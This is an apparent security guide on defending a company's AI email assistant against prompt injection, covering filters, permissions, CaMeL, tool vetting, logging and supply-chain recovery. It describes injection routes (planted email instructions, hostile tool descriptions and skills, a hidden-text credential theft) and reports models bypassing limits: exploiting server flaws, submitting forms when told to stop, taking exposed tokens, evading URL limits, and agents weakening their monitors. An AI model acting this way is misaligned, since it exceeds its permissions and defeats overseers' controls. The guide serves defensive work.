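Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical computer environment had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September, the figure for Fable 5.1 in a similar test was 14%, though the attackers may not have been equally strong. In OpenAI's own test, 3.77% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI generates its automated attacks with GPT-Red, which it also used in training, so outside tests are better evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s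 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

The tool-use section of Gray Swan's benchmark is the most relevant to the company's assistant. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% in that section, compared with 4.1% when the model operated a computer through the screen. A company that can choose between the two should give its assistant a mail tool rather than control of a mail program's window.

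### Why most alarms are false

Malicious messages are rare, so even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms, as a backdoor scanner would. Suppose a large organisation's assistants read a million messages a day, of which 100 are malicious. If a filter catches 95% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

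If the organisation blocks every flagged message, its assistants lose about 10,000 legitimate messages a day. If people review the flagged messages instead, at two minutes each, the work takes 336 hours a day, or 42 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would see about 105 false alarms for each real one, and would probably start approving messages without reading them properly.

The filter's supplier may advertise a very different figure. In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless messages, the same filter would raise 950 real alarms and 10 false ones. The supplier could then truthfully say that 99% of the filter's alarms were correct. Buyers should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary mail or measure it themselves.

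Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The last two rows of this table use invented rates to show the trade-off.

| Share of attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Attacks missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 336 hours |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 20 | 36 hours |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 40 | 5 hours |

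The organisation can use two thresholds instead of choosing one row. It blocks the 160 messages above the strictest threshold and has one person review them. The assistant may summarise the other 9,934 suspicious messages, but the application withholds its tools while it does so. A false alarm then inconveniences the user very little, and a planted instruction can at worst distort a summary. Only five malicious messages a day reach the assistant while it has its tools.

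False alarms also add up within a task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of emails, each independently, a request to summarise 50 emails has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. An application that abandoned the whole task at the first alarm would fail too often to be usable, so it should leave out the flagged email and tell the user.

A better classifier can reduce false alarms without a higher threshold. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2's filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1's, and that Anthropic considers them equally robust. Those filters detect dangerous requests by users rather than planted instructions, but the same improvement should be possible for injection filters.

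### Does it help to stack filters?

The argument for stacking filters is that each one makes an attack harder. In attacks on Gemini, PIGuard raised the median number of tries before success from 13 to 46, counting only attacks that eventually succeeded. In Anthropic's coding test, safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, think filters are useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. Anthropic argues that its two layers complement each other because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions.

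The argument against combining filters is that similar filters miss the same attacks. Three of the four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The researchers' adaptive attacks still got through several filters combined. The attacks that Yang's judges missed also overlapped, even when the judges came from different vendors. Anthropic's results don't settle the question, because they show only the combined effect of its two browsing layers.

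In data from Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard with ordinary Llama let through 61% of adaptive attacks. With MetaSecAlign, the version of Llama trained to resist injection, it let through 64%, so the extra layer did not reduce the attacker's eventual success. But the median number of tries rose from 45 to 93.

Stacking safeguards helps most against attackers who can't practise privately, because they must send their 48 extra tries to the company, where they can set off alarms. An attacker with their own copy of the filter and model can test emails unobserved and send only the one that works. In Anthropic's coding test, safeguards blocked most attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

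More filters also mean more false alarms if any one of them can block a message. Suppose two filters each wrongly flag 1% of messages, independently of each other. If the company blocks a message when either filter flags it, the false-alarm rate is almost 2%. If it blocks only when both flag it, the rate falls to 0.01%, but an attacker then has to fool only one of them.

For the assistant, the company should buy one input classifier and put the rest of its effort into other kinds of checks. It should mark every email and document as outside text, because marking takes almost no effort, and remove links and images with ordinary code. The checker for tool requests should see the user's request and the proposed action but not the email, so the attacker's text can mislead it only through the proposed action. The company needs to choose thresholds using several thousand of its own messages, since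 a law firm's normal mail contains many more instructions than a bakery's.

The company can then give a few skilled people a full description of the filters and ask them to break into a test copy of the assistant that contains only made-up mail. If they succeed, the company should look at what the deceived assistant was able to do and remove any tool or permission it didn't need. Adding the attacks to the classifier's training data is not enough, because MetaSecAlign's results suggest that the testers would soon find others.

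## Limiting what a deceived model can do

The company should assume that a malicious email will eventually get past its filter and that the hosted model will follow its instructions. How much the attacker gains then depends on what the assistant's accounts and tools can do. In the original design the attacker gains almost everything, because the mail connector's token opens every mailbox and can send to any address.

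Deterministic controls can limit damage without having to detect an attack. An account without permission to delete mail can't delete it, whether the command resulted from a planted instruction, a hidden trigger in the model's weights or a mistake.

### Fixed rules around the model

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches but can write almost anywhere in the file system. An insider who doesn't work in IT asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The assistant doesn't need to delete messages, change mailbox settings or create forwarding rules, so its token should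 not permit these actions.

The token should also carry the rights of the person asking. If the company has 300 employees and the application requests a short-lived token for one of them, a planted instruction can reach one mailbox instead of 300. This doesn't protect that person. McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the agent follows planted instructions with the user's own privileges, so when the finance director asks for a summary, the attacker can reach everything the director can open. The token for a summary should therefore be read-only, even though its owner is allowed to send mail.

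If the assistant runs code, for example to add up a spreadsheet, it needs a sandbox. The sandbox should start with copies of the files for that task, no credentials and no network connection, and the application should erase it afterwards. Someone has to test the sandbox from the inside, because sandboxes often have gaps their owners don't know about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the open internet connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review that found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling. The review did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though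 none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

A list of permitted network destinations works for an agent much as it does for a gateway, but it has to cover every tool that can send text outside the company. Text can leave through email, web requests, calendar invitations to outside guests and comments on shared documents.

Limits on amounts and rates restrict what an attacker can do before anyone notices. A deceived assistant that sends a message every two seconds could send 14,400 in an eight-hour day, while a cap of 30 a day per employee would stop it within a minute. One message can still carry a lot of data, so the company also needs a limit on attachments. If it also limits each request to opening 100 messages, an attacker gets at most 0.25% of a 40,000-message mailbox per request, though a well-chosen search could find the 100 most valuable ones.

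The last of these controls is human approval, which should be required for actions that nobody can undo. Sometimes the company can make an action reversible instead, for example by holding outgoing mail for five minutes so the sender can cancel it, or by moving files to a recycle bin for 30 days before deleting them. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money. At the second-lowest level, an agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. The same arrangement suits an assistant that handles mail.

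### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

These controls don't determine which tools the assistant may have at the same time. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is exposed to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the attack, because the attacker needs untrusted content to plant an instruction, private data to steal and an external channel to receive that data.

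Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* turns this into the "Agents Rule of Two". Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions that change something, such as deleting a record. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

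The rule is easy to enforce because ordinary code decides which tools a session has. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. A planted instruction can make it delete files or post abuse without touching private data. Harm is also possible without an attacker. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes Claude Haiku 4.5 working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted an invented tip to the police, whose system marked it as spam. The model held no secrets, but it could read any page and submit any form.

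An agent with access to private data and untrusted content but no external channel can still mislead its user. If it falsely reports that a supplier has new bank details, an employee may make the payment themselves.

### Redesigning the assistant

The original assistant has all three properties in every session. The company can split the assistant's work into separate sessions, each with its own tools and starting with an empty prompt. The third row of the table is for a web search feature that the company might add later.

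| Session | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | Worst result of a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and answer | Mail and documents | What the user can open | None, but it can save a draft | A false answer or a misleading draft |
| Send a named file | None; the model sees the user's request and a list of file names | The file, which ordinary code attaches | Email to a recipient the user picks | None, unless an outsider can name files or the user pastes in a stranger's text |
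| Look up a website | Web pages | None | Requests that fetch pages but can't submit forms | A false answer |

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer a customer's question about delivery dates. The application starts a reading session with a read-only token. The model finds the dates and saves a draft, and the session ends. A program that contains no model then shows the draft to the employee, who presses "Send". Only this program has permission to send mail.

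The draft must never enter the prompt of a second model that can send mail, because the stranger's words would look like a colleague's instructions there and the split would provide no protection.

A reply is the hardest case, because the person who planted the instruction is also the legitimate recipient. Someone posing as a customer could ask about delivery dates and hide an instruction to include the company's profit margins in the reply. No list of permitted recipients would prevent this. The application can reduce the risk by limiting a reply session to the conversation and the documents the employee selects. The sending program can also use its own records to list every document the session opened. It shouldn't display a summary by the model, since a deceived model could write a reassuring one.

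The program requires a second confirmation, on a separate screen, before sending mail to an outside address the company has never written to or mail with an attachment labelled confidential. Mail to colleagues goes out with one click.

Internal mail still carries some risk, because colleagues' assistants will read it. A planted instruction that tells each assistant to repeat it in its next draft could spread through the company. In Matsuoka's calculation for two classes of agent, an infected agent infects fewer than one other in its own class on average, but the classes also infect each other, so each generation of infections is 1.092 times as large as the last. After 20 generations, the number of new infections per generation would be almost six times what it was at the start. With external isolation and controls on what agents store, the growth factor falls to 0.381 and the spread soon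 dies out. The assistant should therefore mark mail from colleagues as outside text too, and should not save anything from an email as a permanent memory.

After the redesign, staff can no longer have the assistant answer routine mail while they are on holiday, because that needs all three properties and nobody would be there to approve the drafts. In a narrower version, the model could choose one of five replies that a person has written in advance, and ordinary code could send it. An attacker could then trigger the wrong reply, but couldn't put confidential text into it.

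### Planning before reading: how CaMeL works

Some tasks need private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, all at once. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses fixed rules to run such tasks. It builds on Willison's idea of using one model to plan and act and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains that Willison's pattern alone protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes through them. CaMeL adds labels to protect that data.

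Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the July price list to the address in Dana's last email.

1. A planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It does not see any mail or documents. It writes a short program: fetch Dana's last email, extract an address from it, fetch the July price list, and send the list to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it under a name such as "email_1", which the planning model can refer to but never open.
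3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns an address. If the email also contains an order to forward the payroll file, the order has no effect, because the program has no step for it and the quarantined model can't add one.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The address came from Dana's email. The price list may go to staff and customers.
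5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. Sending the price list to a customer passes. If the employee had asked for the payroll file, whose only permitted readers are in the personnel department, the interpreter would refuse.

The plan fixes which actions can happen, and the labels limit which data those actions can use. An attacker who controls the email can still make the quarantined model return a false address, so the price list may go to the wrong person. If the files are labelled correctly, that person can receive only files that the policy allows them to have. The company could take the list of permitted readers from its document store's sharing settings, but those may well contain mistakes.

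An attacker can also influence a choice that the plan already contains. If the program sends one reply to a complaint and another to an order, the content of the email determines which reply it sends. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, in tests on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks from the previous section, CaMeL gave much better protection than marking outside text, repeating the user's request or restricting the choice of tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. They studied what happens when several agents work together, as they now do in many products. A coordinating agent receives the request and passes parts of it to specialised agents, which treat the coordinator as their user.

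Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL was not enough. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinator's plan was unaffected, but the coordinator then included the summary in its message to the agent that handled notifications. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

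The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool will accept some request that lets outside text shape an agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits messages between agents into an instruction channel and a data channel. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the data channel.

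They tested all this on an adapted AgentDojo with 97 ordinary tasks, and made 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

| Model | Attacks succeed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

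The bottom row shows why the zeros are limited evidence. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so this benchmark can't show what CaMeL adds to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. The team also ran every test without data policies, so the results measure protection of the plan and don't show how well the labels work.

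The drop in completed tasks is clearer in their second test, where an orchestrator shares 112 industrial maintenance tasks among four agents. Using CaMeL in each agent cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL cut it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL cut it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Much of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add an exact description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. A format description doesn't help with a request like "do what Dana asks in her email", because the plan would have to come from the email.

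CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes finer-grained permissions for tool calls. *AutoDojo* (2026) generated new attacks for three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The attacks succeeded 34.7% of the time against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but most of their success rates against CaMeL and a related design, DRIFT, were in the low single digits. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. For example, a rule might require a manager's approval before any payment.

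Separate sessions are the better first step for the company's assistant, because a few programmers can build them in weeks and the employee who presses "Send" would read the email anyway. CaMeL makes more sense for a repetitive task with a predictable plan, such as sending price lists to customers who ask for them. If the company builds CaMeL with several agents, it needs the two-channel version. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on the dangers of several agents interacting as still largely exploratory, so a single agent is the safer choice where it can do the job.

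### Connected tools and skills

CaMeL's planning model trusts the descriptions of its tools, as nearly every agent does, but these descriptions often come from third parties. When the assistant connects to an MCP server, the server sends a description of each tool it offers, and the application puts these descriptions into the prompt. A hostile description could contain an instruction to copy every outgoing message to another address "for delivery tracking". This would work even if nobody used the tool, because the model reads all the descriptions before it chooses one.

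Skills carry the same risk. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The company may want one for writing letters in its house style. A downloaded skill looks to the model much like the operator's own instructions, so an attacker who writes one doesn't need to disguise instructions as data. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical skill with a dormant rule that an ordinary-looking email sets off months later. The rule would remain even if the company deleted the email or replaced the model.

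A tool can also become malicious after the company has approved it. Its author may sell the project or lose control of an account. If someone else hosts the server, it can send a new description without the company downloading anything, and a tool's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. The Five Eyes agencies also warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under a name close to a legitimate one, and of tools that fetch new packages while they run. They add that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which gives even honest authors a reason to exaggerate.

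As the 2026 surveys of MCP servers found, these programs change often and many have had security flaws, so approving a tool once is not enough. The agencies recommend a trusted registry and an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly checks. The company can put this into practice as follows:

1. Ask whether the assistant needs the tool. A fixed report that runs every Monday may do the same job without a model.
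2. Confirm the publisher and the exact name, and obtain the source code if it is available.
3. Record one version by its hash and run the company's own copy, with automatic updates and downloads turned off.
4. Read every description and every line of a skill. Rewrite the descriptions in plain, neutral words, and have the application show the model the company's text instead of the author's.
5. Write down which of the three properties the tool adds, and to which sessions. Reject it for any session that would then have all three.
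6. Issue a credential for that tool alone, with the narrowest rights and an expiry date.
7. Run it for a day on made-up mail and log every connection it opens.
8. Add the version to the approved list with a named owner. At each start, the application compares the tool's name, version and descriptions with the list and disconnects anything that has changed.

The mail connector can go through all eight steps, but the document connector can't, because the vendor runs it and updates it at will. The company can still store a hash of the document connector's tool list and disconnect if the list changes. The company will not notice a change in the vendor's program, so it has to rely on the connector's read-only token to limit the harm.

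### The Five Eyes guidance

The procedure above borrows from guidance that the agencies published on 1 May 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, and it recommends more caution than most companies will want. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cyber security guidance from the Five Eyes countries specifically about agents, and counts over 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

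The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a low-value process is needed before automating it. Organisations should give an agent few permissions at first and add more as they gain experience with it. The system should check permissions at every call, because an approval given at start-up may no longer be appropriate later. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

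Until methods for securing and testing agents mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This favours having the assistant draft messages rather than send them automatically, even though staff will spend a few more seconds on each one.

Taken literally, the advice rules out the assistant, because staff mail is sensitive. The company could follow it more closely by starting with a shared mailbox for general enquiries and a folder of published documents, then adding personal mailboxes for volunteers after a few months. It would learn which limits get in the way while the harm from a mistake is still small.

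The length of the list is a weakness because the agencies don't rank their recommendations, and some are much stronger than others. Removing a permission always works, but having redundant agents check one another's outputs, which the agencies also recommend, is a probabilistic control. The overlap Yang measured between model-based judges suggests that this checking will add less than it appears to. A company with time for ten of the measures should begin with those that ordinary code can enforce.

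### When a model works around its limits

The guidance warns that an agent may find loopholes in its instructions even without an attacker. Five months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave real examples from tests and from the company's own work. It groups them into four kinds: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

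Search Engine Journal describes several of the cases. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and exploited the flaw to run commands there and finish its calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, then used them to query the map's server directly.

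Anthropic attributes most of this to persistence, in which the model looks for another way to finish a task when it can't do so as given. It judges the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. The false tip arrived on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay that Philadelphia's police department called unacceptable.

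In response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it also ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, and it is fixing or removing training exercises that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, new detection tools blocked all the reported cases, but like a filter's score on known attacks, this is weak evidence about cases nobody has seen yet. Cutting the connection is cruder, but it stops every route to an outside website, even those nobody has thought of.

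A session that shouldn't submit forms needs a web tool without that ability, because an instruction to stop before submitting doesn't prevent the model from submitting. An agent may also use any credential it can read, even one that a website exposes by accident, which is one more reason to keep credentials out of its sandbox.

The link-shortening case is the most difficult for fixed rules, because the rule worked as written. Anthropic limited the length of web addresses in some of its tools, partly to make injection attacks harder. The models found a free link-shortening service. The rule restricted length, but the risk depended on where the request went and what it carried. A list of permitted sites that excluded link shorteners would have blocked this workaround.

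### Harmful combinations, approval fatigue and lost usefulness

Rules that apply to each action separately can also miss harm caused by several permitted actions together. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page with integration instructions contained a passage hidden in tiny type. The passage led Gemini to collect credentials and code from the programmer's files and then send them out by opening a malicious website in a browser. Reading files and browsing are both normal in programming, so a rule that approved each separately would have allowed the theft.

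The application can catch such sequences by tracking what a session has already done. It sets one flag when untrusted text enters the session and another when private data does. Once both are set, it disables every tool that can send anything out for the rest of the session. This is a cruder version of CaMeL's labels, because it treats the whole session as contaminated instead of tracking each value. It will sometimes block harmless work, but it takes only a few lines of code and needs no second model.

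People check requests less carefully as they get used to approving them, so asking for approval less often can be safer than asking every time. Suppose each employee sees 40 requests a day and notices 30% of the harmful ones. The company then lets routine actions through under fixed rules, which leaves each employee four requests a day, and employees notice 80% of the harmful ones among these. Even if one attack in ten now passes as routine, the share of attacks stopped rises from 30% to 72%. These rates are invented, but a company could measure its own by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request with a wrong address.

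Suppliers are also moving away from constant approval. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves most actions for the user. The classifier may do better than a tired programmer who clicks "yes" 40 times a day, but it is still a probabilistic control, so the company should keep its fixed rules underneath it.

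The redesigned assistant will also refuse some requests that it allowed last month, and frequent refusals push staff towards tools the company doesn't control. The company should therefore record each request that a rule blocks, with the employee's reason for making it, and review the list after a month. If many people wanted to send meeting notes to the same outside accountant, for instance, the company can add that address to the permitted list and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

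## Detecting a failed layer and recovering

The redesigned assistant can still fail in ways nobody planned for. The company's first clue may be an odd message in someone's sent folder, a large bill from a model provider or a news story about LiteLLM. The company needs to be keeping records before then, because records started afterwards won't show how the failure began.

### What to record

An ordinary server log would show that the application called the gateway at 10:14 and received an answer, but not which email led the model to request the mail tool. The application should give every request its own number, and each component should include that number in its log entries, so an investigator can follow one request from the mailbox to the sent message.

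| Record | What it contains | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Full text, with anything that looks like a credential removed | What did the model read, and what did it reply? |
| Retrieved mail and documents | Identifier and hash of each item | Which item held the planted instruction, and who else's sessions opened it? |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, user and result, including calls that a rule refused | What did the deceived model do or try to do? |
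| Versions | Model version the provider reported, package versions, hash of the container image | Was the faulty version running at the time? |
| Outgoing connections | Destination, time and amount of data, including blocked attempts | Did anything leave, and where did it go? |
| Changes to settings | Who changed which permission, filter or rule | Did someone switch off a layer first? |

The gateway should still leave full prompts out of its own logs, so the application has to send them to a separate store. Because the prompts contain staff mail, the company might keep their full text for 90 days and the other records for a year. Ninety days would be too short for the other records, because the attacker in October first used LiteLLM's exposed key 136 days after the key became public.

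### Where to keep it

During the October attack, someone used a third stolen GitHub account to delete the workflow records for LiteLLM's staging and production systems, according to IT-Administrator. This left investigators with fewer logs. LiteLLM still published a detailed reconstruction two days later, so other records must have survived, but a company shouldn't rely on an intruder failing to delete everything.

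The assistant's logs belong in a separate cloud account with its own login. The application gets a credential that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. The storage service should also block all deletions until the retention period ends, even by an administrator, so that someone who steals the administrator's login can't erase the evidence.

This separation guards against AI agents as well as intruders. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. A program must not control its own monitoring, so the assistant should have no permission to change what the company logs, when an alarm goes off or which filter runs. The same applies to any coding agent the company's developers use, which may otherwise inherit a developer's permission to change all three.

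A protected log can still contain false entries, because an attacker who controls the application controls what it writes. The company can check for them by comparing the application's records with those kept by other systems. If the application logged 12 sent emails and the mail server logged 15, something is wrong. The company also needs an alert for when new entries stop arriving, since an attacker who can't delete entries may stop the application from logging.

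Two other alarms would have worked well in October. The first is a firewall that allows the gateway to connect to only four destinations. The malware sent what it stole to a "healthcheck" address on a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, which a person skimming a list of connections could easily have mistaken for routine traffic. The firewall would have blocked the connection and raised an alarm the first time Python started. The second is a decoy credential, such as a cloud key that no real program uses and that gives access to nothing. Any attempt to use it means that someone has copied the credentials stored beside it.

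### The October attack as a race

The table combines the timeline from Jensen and Wang with times from Help Net Security and TecnoAndroid.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI | – |
| By 11:46 | Several security companies have noticed it | 6 minutes |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it | About 1 h 15 min |
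| 13:23 | PyPI stops distributing it | 1 h 44 min |
| 13:51 | GitHub's container registry stops serving the images | 2 h 12 min |
| 14:20 | The images disappear from Docker Hub | 2 h 41 min |
| About 16:10 | The attacker starts testing stolen cloud credentials | 4 h 30 min |

If the 49,000 downloads came at a steady rate, about 2,800 happened before the first security company noticed anything, and more than 30,000 others happened between then and when LiteLLM found out. Faster scanning would have helped much less than a faster way to reach someone who could withdraw the package. The images on Docker Hub stayed up longest because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to that registry. The number of victims is certainly smaller than the number of downloads, since one build pipeline may fetch the same package many times.

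The deadline for victims is slightly uncertain because Martin counts the four and a half hours from the upload, while Help Net Security counts them from when the data left victims' systems. The first victims lost their data within minutes of the upload, so a company should plan for the earlier time, 16:10.

A company that heard about the attack when PyPI withdrew the package had 2 hours and 47 minutes left until 16:10 UTC. One that downloaded a container image just before 14:20 UTC had less than two hours from infection. In California, 16:10 UTC was 9:10 a.m., so a team that started work at 9:00 had ten minutes.

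Suppose a company needs an hour to find the affected machines and 20 minutes to isolate them, which leaves 87 minutes before the deadline. If revoking a credential takes five minutes, one person can revoke 17 in that time and three people can revoke 51. These figures are invented, but they show that the company won't have time to work out which credentials exist, so it needs to have three lists ready.

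First, an organisation must know exactly what ran on each machine, and when. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that finding the tag "latest" in a configuration file doesn't show which image started. Only the image's hash and the start time do. Checking LiteLLM's official source code, which stayed clean, would not have helped.

Second, it needs a list of every credential each machine could reach, including those of unrelated programs. The malware collected SSH keys (used to log in to servers), saved browser passwords and the login files of AI coding tools. On cloud machines, it also requested the temporary credentials that the provider issues to the machine.

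The third list, which few inventories include, records where each credential can be revoked, two people authorized to revoke it, and what will stop working when they do.

Replacing the keys can still help after the deadline. Wiz saw the attacker check whether stolen Amazon accounts could run AI models, which criminals use at the victim's expense, but go further in only a few environments. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Other buyers or thieves may try the same keys much later. In August, Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

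### The order of recovery

In this hypothetical case, the company had not yet adopted its pinning policy when a developer rebuilt the gateway at noon UTC on 21 October. The steps below follow the advice that LiteLLM and several security companies gave affected users.

1. **Isolate the machine.** Cut its network connections, but don't restart it, because a restart can erase evidence. Copy the disk if possible. Openwall (2026), in an advisory on the March release, likewise recommended isolating the environment and reviewing its network traffic and any unexpected changes.

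2. **Don't start Python.** Python runs certain files every time it starts, and the malware had put its code there. The standard way to check which version is installed is to ask pip, but pip is itself a Python program, so the check would run the theft again. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, suggests searching the package folders for the malicious files by name, which needs only the operating system's own tools.

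3. **Rebuild from a known clean state.** Ankura (2026) describes deleting the three malicious files by hand and returning to version 1.106.2. That removes the known malware, but a background process also checked every hour for more code to download and run. Researchers saw only test values in the file that controlled it, and GitHub later removed the file, so most victims probably received nothing more. A rebuilt machine doesn't depend on that being true. The company should build the new image on a pipeline that never ran the bad version, and clear any private package cache, which could still hold a copy after PyPI has removed its own.

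4. **Revoke and replace every credential the machine could reach.** For the gateway, this means the provider keys, the master key, the keys it issued to applications, the database password and everything else in its environment. Removing the malware doesn't affect the thief's copies.

5. **Search for misuse.** Look for the machine's cloud credentials in use from outside the company, new accounts or keys, and unexplained spending on models.

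With less than three hours available, revocation should begin during the first step, from an unaffected computer, but new credentials have to wait for the rebuild. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the background process repeated the theft every hour, so the attacker could obtain a new key within an hour of its being placed on an infected machine with internet access.

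The search comes last because it doesn't stop the thief. Finding nothing doesn't justify skipping the fourth step, because restarting containers or emptying temporary folders can remove the traces, as Cornelißen notes LiteLLM itself warned.

The advice to assume theft applied to machines with internet access. If the company's gateway had already allowed connections to only the four permitted destinations, it would have blocked direct connections to the attacker's server. The company should still replace the keys, but it could take a day instead of an afternoon.

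### Why partial rotation fails

Replacing credentials, which security teams call rotation, can leave an attacker with access if some of the old ones still work. Aqua Security acknowledges in *trivy supply chain attack* that the rotation in its first response to the theft from Trivy's pipeline was not comprehensive, and that the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked. A statement quoted by Help Net Security adds that the rotation took a few days, during which an attacker with one valid token could have used it to read the new secrets as Aqua issued them.

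Replacing stolen tokens in a careful order is not always enough. Suppose an attacker holds two tokens, A and B, and each gives access to the place where the company stores the other. If the company replaces A first, the attacker uses B to read the new A. When the company then replaces B, the attacker uses the new A to read the new B. This can continue indefinitely unless the company revokes both tokens before it issues either replacement. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* draws the same lesson.

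Revoking every credential at once stops every system that uses them, which a hospital may not be able to accept. It can reduce the disruption by dividing credentials into groups, so that those in one group can't be used to read another group's secrets, and rotating one whole group at a time. If the assistant has its own gateway, database and provider keys, as the company arranged earlier, its group is small and the rest of the company can keep working while those keys are rotated.

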